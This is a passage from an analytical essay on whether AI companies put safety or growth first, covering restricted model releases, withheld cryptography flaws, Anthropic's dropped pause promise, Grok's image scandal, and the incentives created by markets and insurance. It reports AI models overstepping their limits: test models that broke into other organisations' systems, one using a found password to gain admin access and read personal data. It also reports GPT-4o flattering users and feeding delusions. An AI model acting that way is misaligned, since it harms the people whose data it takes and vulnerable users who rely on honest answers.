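Critics have said much the same about Mythos, arguing that calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its power to buyers, and that newspapers will repeat the claim for free. Other sceptics suspect that Anthropic lacked the computing power to meet demand for the model and presented the shortage as caution.

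If the second charge is true, the restriction may have cost Anthropic nothing. Suppose Anthropic had enough processors for 50 large customers and 500 wanted the model. It would have had to turn 450 away even if it had no concerns about hacking. If it had enough for all 500, it gave up the income from 450 of them for safety. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing how many processors were free that April.

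Anthropic's choice of customers fits its stated reason for limiting access better than a shortage of processors does. A company short of processors can raise its price until only 50 customers are left, and those would be the ones with the most money to spend. Anthropic picked companies that maintain or protect widely used software. However, big technology companies are also rich customers, and a few months of privileged access is a good way to win their loyalty.

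The marketing charge is harder to test, because a true warning is also good advertising. The model's abilities seem to have been real. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic methods, though neither attack affected systems in use. Anthropic's warning was therefore better founded than OpenAI's in 2019, but the company might still have chosen a limited release partly for the publicity.

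How much Anthropic gave up depends on how long it would have stayed ahead. A company can charge a high price for a model that no rival can match, but only until rivals catch up. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising its own product with advanced hacking abilities, also for a small set of partners. Each month of restricted sales may have used up a large part of Anthropic's lead.

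OpenAI's decision to do the same suggests that restricted release can also be good business. By June it was selling vetted security firms a version of its cyber model that refused fewer requests. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described a race to get such models to defenders. In September OpenAI also limited the first release of Astra, a decision that Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. Believers in a race to the top would hope for roughly this, but one would also expect it if both companies had found that security firms pay well for a tool others can't get, and that selling only to them reduces the chance of a lawsuit after an attack.

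The restriction benefited the public, whatever its motive. People are safer when a flaw in their browser is fixed before criminals find it, even if they have never heard of Glasswing. But the restriction is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives than the refusal of the Pentagon's terms, because it had several commercial advantages from the start and nobody outside the company can estimate what it cost.

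### The attacks that Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret

On 5 December 2026 both companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, passwords and payments private. The companies could have published their discoveries to great acclaim, but their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods used and the exact dates of the discoveries.

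The companies had already told the US government about the discovery, and on 2 December it urged the operators of its most sensitive systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography. Mathematicians designed these methods to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say the methods don't share the weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat.

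The companies said they test their models for such abilities before release so that defenders have time to act. Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until its owner has repaired it, which took about seven months for Google's chatbot platform. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, so this secret may have to be kept much longer. It may come out sooner, because two companies found weaknesses independently within months and, according to the statement, "American labs are not the only research labs".

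Each company gave up scientific credit and good publicity by withholding the methods. The companies also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, which may frustrate some legitimate cryptographers. They moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. This takes a lot of engineering work, but it protects the companies' secrets and their customers' data.

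A company interested only in profit would almost certainly have kept the methods secret too. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the same internet as everybody else, and publishing a way to attack it could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. They still got much of the publicity, because they announced that their unreleased models could do important new mathematics. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that they used the announcement to argue against limits on American companies' cryptography research.

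Anthropic's choice of what to publish suggests that it doesn't keep results secret only to guard its research from competitors. It described the two attacks it found with Mythos Preview in July, which affected no systems in use, and later released papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer methods. It withheld the results that could help someone attack systems people depend on now. This is the right rule for a company that wants to avoid harm, but a company worried only about its reputation would follow it too.

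Secrecy also caused problems for other people. Johnson writes that the lack of detail led to increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks were days or weeks from disaster. US agencies added to the confusion when one notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" and three agencies said on the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. A hospital's IT manager, for example, can't find out which of her systems to replace first.

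The two companies kept the secret even though they were competitors and each could have tried to publish first and take the credit. But neither had to delay a product or give up a large customer to do this, so the case is weak evidence of how they would behave if restraint meant losing time or money.

The companies say that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this without the dates. A company that waited two months to improve its own defences before telling the government would have put its own interests ahead of everyone else's. Reporting the finding within days, before the company knew how officials would react or whether they would restrict its research, would be better evidence of public spirit than the decision to keep the methods secret.

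## Decisions in which safety gave way to growth

The companies that paused training or lost contracts over safety in 2026 have also made decisions in which growth seems to have mattered more than safety. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT because users liked it, although some of its own testers did not. Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, and xAI let people make sexualised pictures of strangers. But all three decisions brought bad publicity, so even a company that wanted only profit might have decided differently had it foreseen the reaction.

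### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and it began to praise almost anything users suggested. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when a user jokingly proposed a soggy cereal café, ChatGPT answered that the idea had promise. OpenAI later admitted that the update also made ChatGPT more likely to feed users' anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

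The flattery came from the way OpenAI scored the model's answers in training. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into the cereal café. In this invented example, the older signals give an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The total depends on how much weight the thumbs get:

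| Weight on users' thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Suppose training favours flattery once users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings make up more than a third of the reward. If the ratings start at 20% and engineers separately test two changes that each add ten points, both changes will seem harmless, but together they will make the model flatter users. OpenAI thinks something similar happened with its update, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

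#### What the tests and the testers found

OpenAI A/B tested the best few versions on a small number of users. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH inside the company, and four employees told the Times that users were also more likely to come back to it daily. How often users returned had become an important measure for the people who ran ChatGPT, so HH looked good for business. In its own explanation, OpenAI said only that the users who tried the model had liked it.

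A test of this kind can easily miss serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test on 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. Even if the new version made all 70 worse, the average rating would hardly change, and some of them might press thumbs-up because the chatbot agreed with their delusions.

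The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the flattery. OpenAI gave a milder account, writing that some testers had felt the model was "slightly" off but that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The difference matters for judging motive, because launching despite vague unease is less careless than launching despite a specific warning.

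OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that a model had to pass before release, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. In autumn 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use does harm, but it already gave OpenAI a reason not to treat frequent use as a sign of a good product.

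#### The withdrawal and what came after

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, after many complaints, it had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it went further and called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when users' ratings were good.

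The quick withdrawal is weak evidence that OpenAI cared about vulnerable users, because its most vocal customers hated the update. The choice of replacement was less reassuring, because OpenAI went back to the late March version, which was also too flattering by Altman's own account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding over earlier ones, so it gave hundreds of millions of people a model with a milder form of a fault it had just apologised for.

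The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't have caused most of this harm. The reporters couldn't determine how each person would have fared without a chatbot, but the cases show how serious the possible harm was when OpenAI kept the March version.

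OpenAI did replace it in August with GPT-5, which outside experts found safer. Some users complained that the new model was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The pressure that had favoured HH was still there, though OpenAI had by then added ways of detecting distress, and a company can pursue growth without bringing back the flattery.

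OpenAI clearly misjudged its own interest in releasing HH, which damaged its reputation and gained it a few days of use. It is less clear that OpenAI misjudged its interest in keeping, all summer, a model that still flattered users, though less. Many people enjoyed talking to that model, and some felt they had lost a friend when OpenAI removed it. The most serious harm was to a small number of users and their families, and OpenAI would pay only if they could trace that harm to the chatbot.

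### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause AI development without ever having had to act on it. In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay new models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

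The promise became weaker in stages:

| Version | When Anthropic would stop or delay | What it could do if a rival was careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its models outgrew the required safeguards | Loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe |
| 2.2, May 2025 | When a model in training needed stronger security than it had in place | Lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, while urging the US government to act |
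| 3.0, February 2026 | To contain catastrophic risk while it had a clear lead, or to match rivals that all had strong safeguards | Carry on, and explain publicly why it thought the risk was justified |

The exception in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in a footnote, and many people who relied on the promise seem not to have noticed it. The two conditions in the last row apply only to models able to speed up research dramatically, for example by fitting two years of recent AI progress into one. Anthropic didn't remove any safeguard it already had.

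#### Why Anthropic changed its mind

The old policy was becoming more likely to hold Anthropic back. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model couldn't yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was getting harder to rule out. The next threshold after that would have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by governments. According to Anthropic (2026), the research organisation RAND had described its own highest security standard, designed to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". A company that had promised to meet such requirements before going on might have had to stop for a long time.

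Anthropic is no longer bound by its own safety pauses, which frees it from the commercial risk of pausing while competitors continue. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that making unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

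Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason for continuing development that doesn't depend on profit. The danger to the world comes from all AI developers together. If one company pauses development to improve its safeguards and the others don't, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that paused also loses its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. The world could then be less safe than if that company had continued.

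This argument applies the race-to-the-top case for building AI to the question of whether to stop. It has the same weakness, because it depends on an estimate of how much good the company's influence does, which its staff have reasons to overrate. In 2023 Anthropic had already rejected a similar excuse, writing that the dangers of other companies' language models didn't make it acceptable for its own to be catastrophically dangerous.

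Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave the company a reason to decide that its model hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger a costly pause. Suppose two tests suggest that a model could help make a biological weapon and two suggest that it couldn't. A manager who must halt a billion-dollar project if the model is found dangerous will look hard for flaws in the first two. Dropping the automatic pause makes it easier to be honest about the danger, but it also removes the strongest response to it.

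#### The critics' answer

Many critics accept that a pause by Anthropic alone might do little good, but they object that people had relied on its promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People had decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it partly on that basis. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking its word.

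Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replied that he had always expected large changes to such a new kind of policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he asked people to judge the changes on their merits. He argued that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, "not hard to ...". In the discussion of his post, he said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, or of people who had made important plans based on those promises. But if a company's leaders can rewrite a promise whenever they think it unwise, outsiders still have little to rely on beyond their trust in those leaders.

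Williams and Freund also question the claim that a pause by one company would be futile. Anthropic would have shown by stopping that it took the danger seriously, which might have moved governments to act. Publishing a report that the risk was unacceptable while carrying on would have much less effect. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation. The revision somewhat alarmed them at first, but they came to view it fairly favourably because they thought it better to admit the limits of a promise than to leave in place one that the company wouldn't honour.

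In place of the promise it dropped, Anthropic began to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The company sets the goals and mostly assesses its own progress. It must get outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a very capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public purpose, the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also stated explicitly that it remained free to pause.

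Anthropic used that freedom when it paused some of its training for several weeks that summer, so a company can pause without having promised to. Mowshowitz had written in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost. It is debatable whether several weeks counts as an extended period. OpenAI had also already announced its own pause.

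#### Whether it was bad business

The revision probably served Anthropic's commercial interest. Buyers of coding software had little reason to care about a pause that had never happened, and Claude's business sales were growing quickly. The main drawback was a loss of trust among safety researchers and policy experts, which may matter more later if Anthropic needs them to believe a new promise. A company that thought only of appearances might have kept the old wording and used the exception in the footnote if it needed to. Announcing the change early brought hostile headlines, which is slight evidence of the leaders' honesty, although breaking the promise just before a big launch would have brought worse ones.

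The timing also makes it hard to believe that greed alone explains the decisions. In the same week, Anthropic dropped a promise that might one day have caused it to fall behind the other leading companies, and kept the two limits on military use that led to the federal ban on Claude. This fits the weaker version of the competition view. A company can survive losing a large customer, but its leaders may not believe it can survive a long halt while its rivals continue.

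### Sexualised images made with Grok

Most of the people harmed by xAI's image tool had not used it. In late December 2025, the social network X, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, let users ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit pictures posted there. Users soon asked Grok to alter photos of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok often posted the results publicly, where the person in the photograph could see them.

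From a sample of Grok's images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total isn't a count of victims, because it may include images of adults who had consented or who didn't exist, but even a small fraction of it would represent many people.

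xAI had some safeguards. Its rules for users already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The rules didn't stop the software from producing the pictures, though, and xAI had been using looser limits to attract customers. In August 2025 it had launched a "spicy" setting for its image and video tool, and a journalist at The Verge reported that the tool made topless videos of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. That was a public warning, months before X added the editing button.

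People inside the company may also have raised warnings. CNN reported in January 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Musk had been unhappy at a meeting some weeks earlier about restrictions on Grok's image tool. Three members of xAI's small safety team announced around that time they were leaving. None of this shows that the three objected to this feature in particular, or that anyone predicted what users would do with it.

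#### What xAI restricted, and when

On 9 January X restricted Grok's replies so that only paying subscribers could use them to create and edit images. A spokesman for the British prime minister objected that this turned making unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, and the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. X said the same day that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month.

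Musk put the responsibility on users. He said anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He also accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship. A defender of free expression could sincerely hold this view, but it doesn't explain why a woman should have to put up with a stranger replying to her post with an edited picture of her.

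OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model within three days of finishing the release, whereas X took about three weeks to restrict the editing of real people's pictures. One would expect this difference if both companies were responding to their customers, because ChatGPT's users were complaining about the product, while many of Grok's users had got what they asked for. Musk's dislike of restrictions probably slowed X's response too. Competition is a poor explanation for X's delay, since Google and OpenAI wanted many of the same users and had stricter limits on pictures of real people.

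xAI's launch of the feature looks like a commercial mistake as well as a failure to protect outsiders, because even a company that cared only about money should have foreseen that governments would act over sexualised pictures of children. The commercial mistake wasn't obvious at first. The scandal brought Grok a great deal of attention, and on 6 January, while it was under way, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors, who had probably agreed to invest before they knew how serious the problem was. The threat of fines and of losing whole countries as markets then made the feature much less attractive, and xAI restricted it.

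### What internal records would show

The remedy depends on whether these companies miscalculated. A company that harms outsiders by mistake and loses money as a result needs better tests and people who can stop a launch. If the company correctly expected to profit from the harm, better tests may only help it estimate how much harm it can cause before it loses money.

Suppose a launch would bring in $50 million, and a scandal would cost $400 million. A company interested only in profit should launch if it thinks the chance of a scandal is below 12.5%. If its staff estimated 2% and the scandal happened anyway, they were unlucky or bad at forecasting. If they estimated 30% and the company launched, profit alone can't explain the decision. Perhaps an executive ignored the estimate, wanted the product for other reasons or feared a rival more than a scandal. If nobody made an estimate, that would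 suggest the company was careless.

At OpenAI, the messages in the Slack channel about flattery and the notes of the meeting that approved HH would show whether the people who made the decision had read a specific warning or only heard that the model felt odd. The A/B test results would show how much extra use those people expected. If the company compared the March version with earlier ones before restoring it, that comparison would show how much flattery the company knowingly accepted in return for better mathematics and coding.

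At xAI, the most revealing documents would be any requests for stricter filters made before the editing button appeared, and any records of who refused them and why. Forecasts of new subscriptions would show whether the company expected sexual images to bring in money. Documents from the days before 9 January would help explain why it restricted the tool to subscribers. The company may have thought that people who had given their payment details would behave better, or it may have wanted to sell the feature.

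Anthropic's early 2026 tests of unreleased models would show how close it thought it was to a compulsory pause when it changed the policy. If a pause was only months away, commercial pressure becomes a more likely explanation for the change. Its financial plans since 2023 would be just as informative, because it had promised to manage its money so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic accepted a financial cost to keep that promise credible if it built a cash reserve or negotiated loan terms that allowed for months without a new model, but very little cost if it made no such preparations.

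## Whether customers, investors, insurers and courts reward trustworthy AI

The view that safety is profitable assumes that somebody outside the company will reward it. A bank might pay more for a chatbot that keeps customers' information private, and investors might pay more for shares in a company that avoids scandals. An insurer might charge that company less, and a court might make its careless rivals compensate the people they harm. The evidence suggests that all of these rewards exist to some extent, but mostly when the harm falls on the buyer or when somebody can trace it to its source.

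### Why careful companies may earn no more

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that the market doesn't reward trustworthy AI because buyers can't recognise it. A company that tested its system for a year describes it in much the same words as one that tested for a week, so buyers discount both companies' claims.

The economist George Akerlof called this a "market for lemons", after the American word for a bad used car. As an invented example, suppose a carefully built chatbot is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costs its maker $85,000, while a careless one is worth $60,000 and costs $50,000. If hospitals can't tell them apart and assume both are equally common, they will pay at most $80,000. The careful company can't cover its costs at that price, so it leaves the market or cuts its testing. Hospitals then learn that only careless chatbots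 are left and pay $60,000, although they would have paid more for a careful one.

Publishing more information about an AI system may not help the company that sells it. A company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, rivals and potential plaintiffs information they can use against it. A rival that keeps quiet avoids this risk. Buyers also have little reason to believe a description that nobody has checked.

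Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent bodies to certify AI systems. Certifiers would examine the whole system in use, including the staff who supervise it, and would keep checking it after launch. Certification would have several levels, and to reach the higher ones a company would need evidence that the system had benefited people. For a hospital chatbot, that might be evidence that patients got appointments sooner. Of the ten existing schemes and tools the researchers compared, only the Swiss Digital Trust Label scored well at giving buyers a signal they could use.

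The best precedent for the view that customers will reward trustworthy AI is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customer data. No law required it, but large businesses began asking suppliers for an independent security report before buying, so suppliers that wanted those sales had to get one.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that leading companies already keep test results, logs and incident records. They say these would be enough for the lowest level of certification, despite the objection that nobody can yet measure trustworthiness well enough. They also argue that certification can start while lawmakers are still debating, in reply to people who would prefer a law.

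An older attempt at certifying trust, privacy seals for websites, went badly. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results*, found that sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe checked applicants too lightly, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. A stricter scheme, BBBOnline, did somewhat better. AI certifiers would have to be strict even if the companies they assess were paying them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that the industry could capture a certifier.

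Certification would also solve only part of the problem, because it informs buyers but doesn't give them a reason to care about other people. If certificates showed that one image tool makes sexual pictures of strangers and another refuses, some customers would choose the first tool for that reason.

### What business customers choose and what consumers reward

Buyers of AI models seem to want more than measured intelligence. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of AI models through the marketplace OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, yet closed models still got most of the use. Buyers may be paying for security and reliability, but they may also be paying for convenience or for abilities that the tests miss, so the price difference doesn't show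 how much they value trust alone.

Contracts indicate more directly how much protection buyers insist on. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms for businesses limit what it owes a customer to the amount that customer paid in the previous 12 months. A business that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million through a fault in the model could usually recover no more than $200,000.

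According to CSIS, large businesses routinely accept terms from AI suppliers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few companies sell leading models. They would presumably like better protection, but they won't give up the best models to get it. Intellectual property, a risk that a buyer's lawyers can easily see, is an exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to cover customers who face claims over it.

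Sales figures support the same conclusion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz mainly blames the quality of its models compared with rivals' and problems over data retention. This is one commentator's interpretation, and he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. If he is right, business customers cared about how well the models worked and what happened to their own data, which is the kind of safety the commercial view expects them to pay for.

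Consumers give companies weaker reasons to be trustworthy, because a company that earns money from their attention can gain by telling them what they want to hear, as OpenAI showed with an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT that year anyway, so distrust alone does little harm to a company's business.

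### What investors notice

Investors could reward trustworthy companies even if customers didn't, by paying more for their shares. Economists usually measure this with an *event study*, which compares a share's movement after some news with what the rest of the market would lead one to expect:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β measures how strongly it follows the market. Suppose α is 0 and β is 1.2. If the market rises by 1% on the day of a scandal and the company's shares fall by 2%, the abnormal return is −3.2%.

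Studies of data breaches suggest how much an AI failure might reduce a company's market value. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their value within two days of announcing a security breach. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found that leaks of personal data led to a fall of only about 0.6% on the day of the announcement, and the effect soon stopped being statistically significant. The samples differ, but investors may worry less when the main victims are the people whose data leaked. Even so, if it lasted, a 0.6% loss at a company worth $1 trillion would be $6 billion, enough to pay for a lot of safeguards.

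The most famous share-price fall after an AI error is hard to interpret. In February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot making a mistake about a space telescope. Investors were also disappointed by a Google event that day and feared that Microsoft's new chatbot would take away search customers. They may have been punishing Google for falling behind, which would have encouraged it to move faster.

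We can't use share prices to measure how investors reacted when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, because neither company was publicly traded at the time. Investors in private companies may not know how to judge such risks. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to be more successful financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and investors can say that responsible AI helps companies succeed without investing on that basis.

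### The harms in Anthropic's prospectus

American companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors what could make those shares lose value. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, therefore gives an unusual view of which harms a leading AI company considers a financial risk to itself. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The length is weak evidence of concern, because a company that warns investors about a risk is harder to sue for hiding it.

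These are some of the harms and the ways in which Anthropic thinks they could hurt its business:

| Harm or event | Possible cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| A serious safety incident, even with another company's AI | New regulation and damage to reputation and sales |
| Claude misbehaves while writing code or doing research for Anthropic | Flaws in the company's systems and future models |
| A catastrophe caused by AI | Losses larger than the insurance industry may be able to cover |
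| The dispute with the Pentagon | Customers delay purchases or demand extra protection in contracts |
| Anthropic's own public warnings about AI | Opponents use them against it in court |

The first row shows that a careful company has a financial interest in its rivals' safety as well as its own. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) also reports Anthropic's warning that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. The last row shows that being honest about danger can cost a company money, a problem with voluntary disclosure that Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe.

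Anthropic also told investors that four of its models had got into other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Mills describes one that used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read somebody's personal information. That person was harmed whether or not Anthropic loses money over the incident. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

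Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the filing covers how AI could hurt the company's shareholders but not how its products could hurt everyone else. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed, including a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and a Kenyan worker whose job was to label traumatic material. He writes that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. He wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harm to outsiders.

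The omission doesn't show that Anthropic is indifferent to other people, because a prospectus is meant to inform investors and many of the harms in the register had nothing to do with Anthropic. But Chakravorti is right that investors who read only the prospectus will learn about a harm to strangers mainly when it could also hurt the company. In the earlier safeguard example, they would see the $4,000 that the safeguard saves the company but not the $50,000 that it saves other people.

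How Anthropic presents itself to investors may also reveal what it thinks they want. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety, and tries to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If investors paid extra for costly caution, Anthropic would probably advertise its caution. But the tone could also be explained by lawyers' reluctance to make promises.

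### How insurance could reward safety

Insurers have a direct interest in preventing accidents they would have to pay for. Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance each year of an accident that costs $100 million. An insurer would expect to pay $2 million a year and charge a little more than that. If a safeguard that costs $600,000 a year halves the chance of an accident, the insurer can cut the premium by about $1 million, so the safeguard pays for itself. An uninsured company would also save an average of $1 million a year, but its managers may overlook this because no accident happens in 49 years out of 50.

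Insurers have helped improve safety in other industries. CSIS notes that fire insurers founded the body that writes many American fire safety codes, and that car insurers funded the crash-test ratings that have influenced vehicle design for decades. But insurance can also make a company careless, since someone else will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers, since the market does least to prevent those.

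Many insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. State regulators have approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. Insurers don't have to use these exclusions, and AIG has said it doesn't currently plan to use its own. A few specialists reward good practice, including insurers at Beazley who ask about a business's AI governance before covering it. But specialist policies generally pay at most $25 million to $50 million.

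Insurers struggle to price AI risk because they can't see how a business uses AI and because past losses vary widely, from 812 Canadian dollars for wrong information from an Air Canada chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer that can't tell which companies have a safeguard has to charge them all the same price, so companies get less reward for being safe, as in the market for lemons.

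#### Why catastrophes are different

Insurance normally works because accidents are independent. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. Their insurer expects to pay $10 million, and if the losses are independent, a fund of $20 million will be enough in all but one or two years in a thousand. If all 1,000 instead use the same AI model, and a single fault would hit them all together, the average loss is still $10 million a year. But the insurer now faces a 1% chance of losing $1 billion in a single year, and needs a fund 50 times as large to cover it.

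Model developers can't buy nearly enough insurance for themselves. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of its copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that even the insurance industry "in the aggregate" might not have enough money after a catastrophe.

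An AI company also has little reason to buy full cover for a catastrophe. It can't lose more than it owns, so insurance beyond that point would mostly protect its victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that the developers own together. Under this proposal, a developer could not meet the requirement with a *captive*, an insurance company that it alone owns. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which can help with budgeting but don't bring in an outsider with money at stake.

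Governments could cover the largest losses, as the United States has done for nuclear accidents since 1957. CSIS recommends preparing such a scheme for AI. It would help victims, but developers would have less reason to prevent these losses if the government didn't charge them for the risk.

#### Research that would protect every company

Insurers could also help pay for safety research that benefits the whole industry. LawAI, a legal research group, compares such research to fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours even though the homeowner pays the whole cost. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house, so it has more reason to fund the work.

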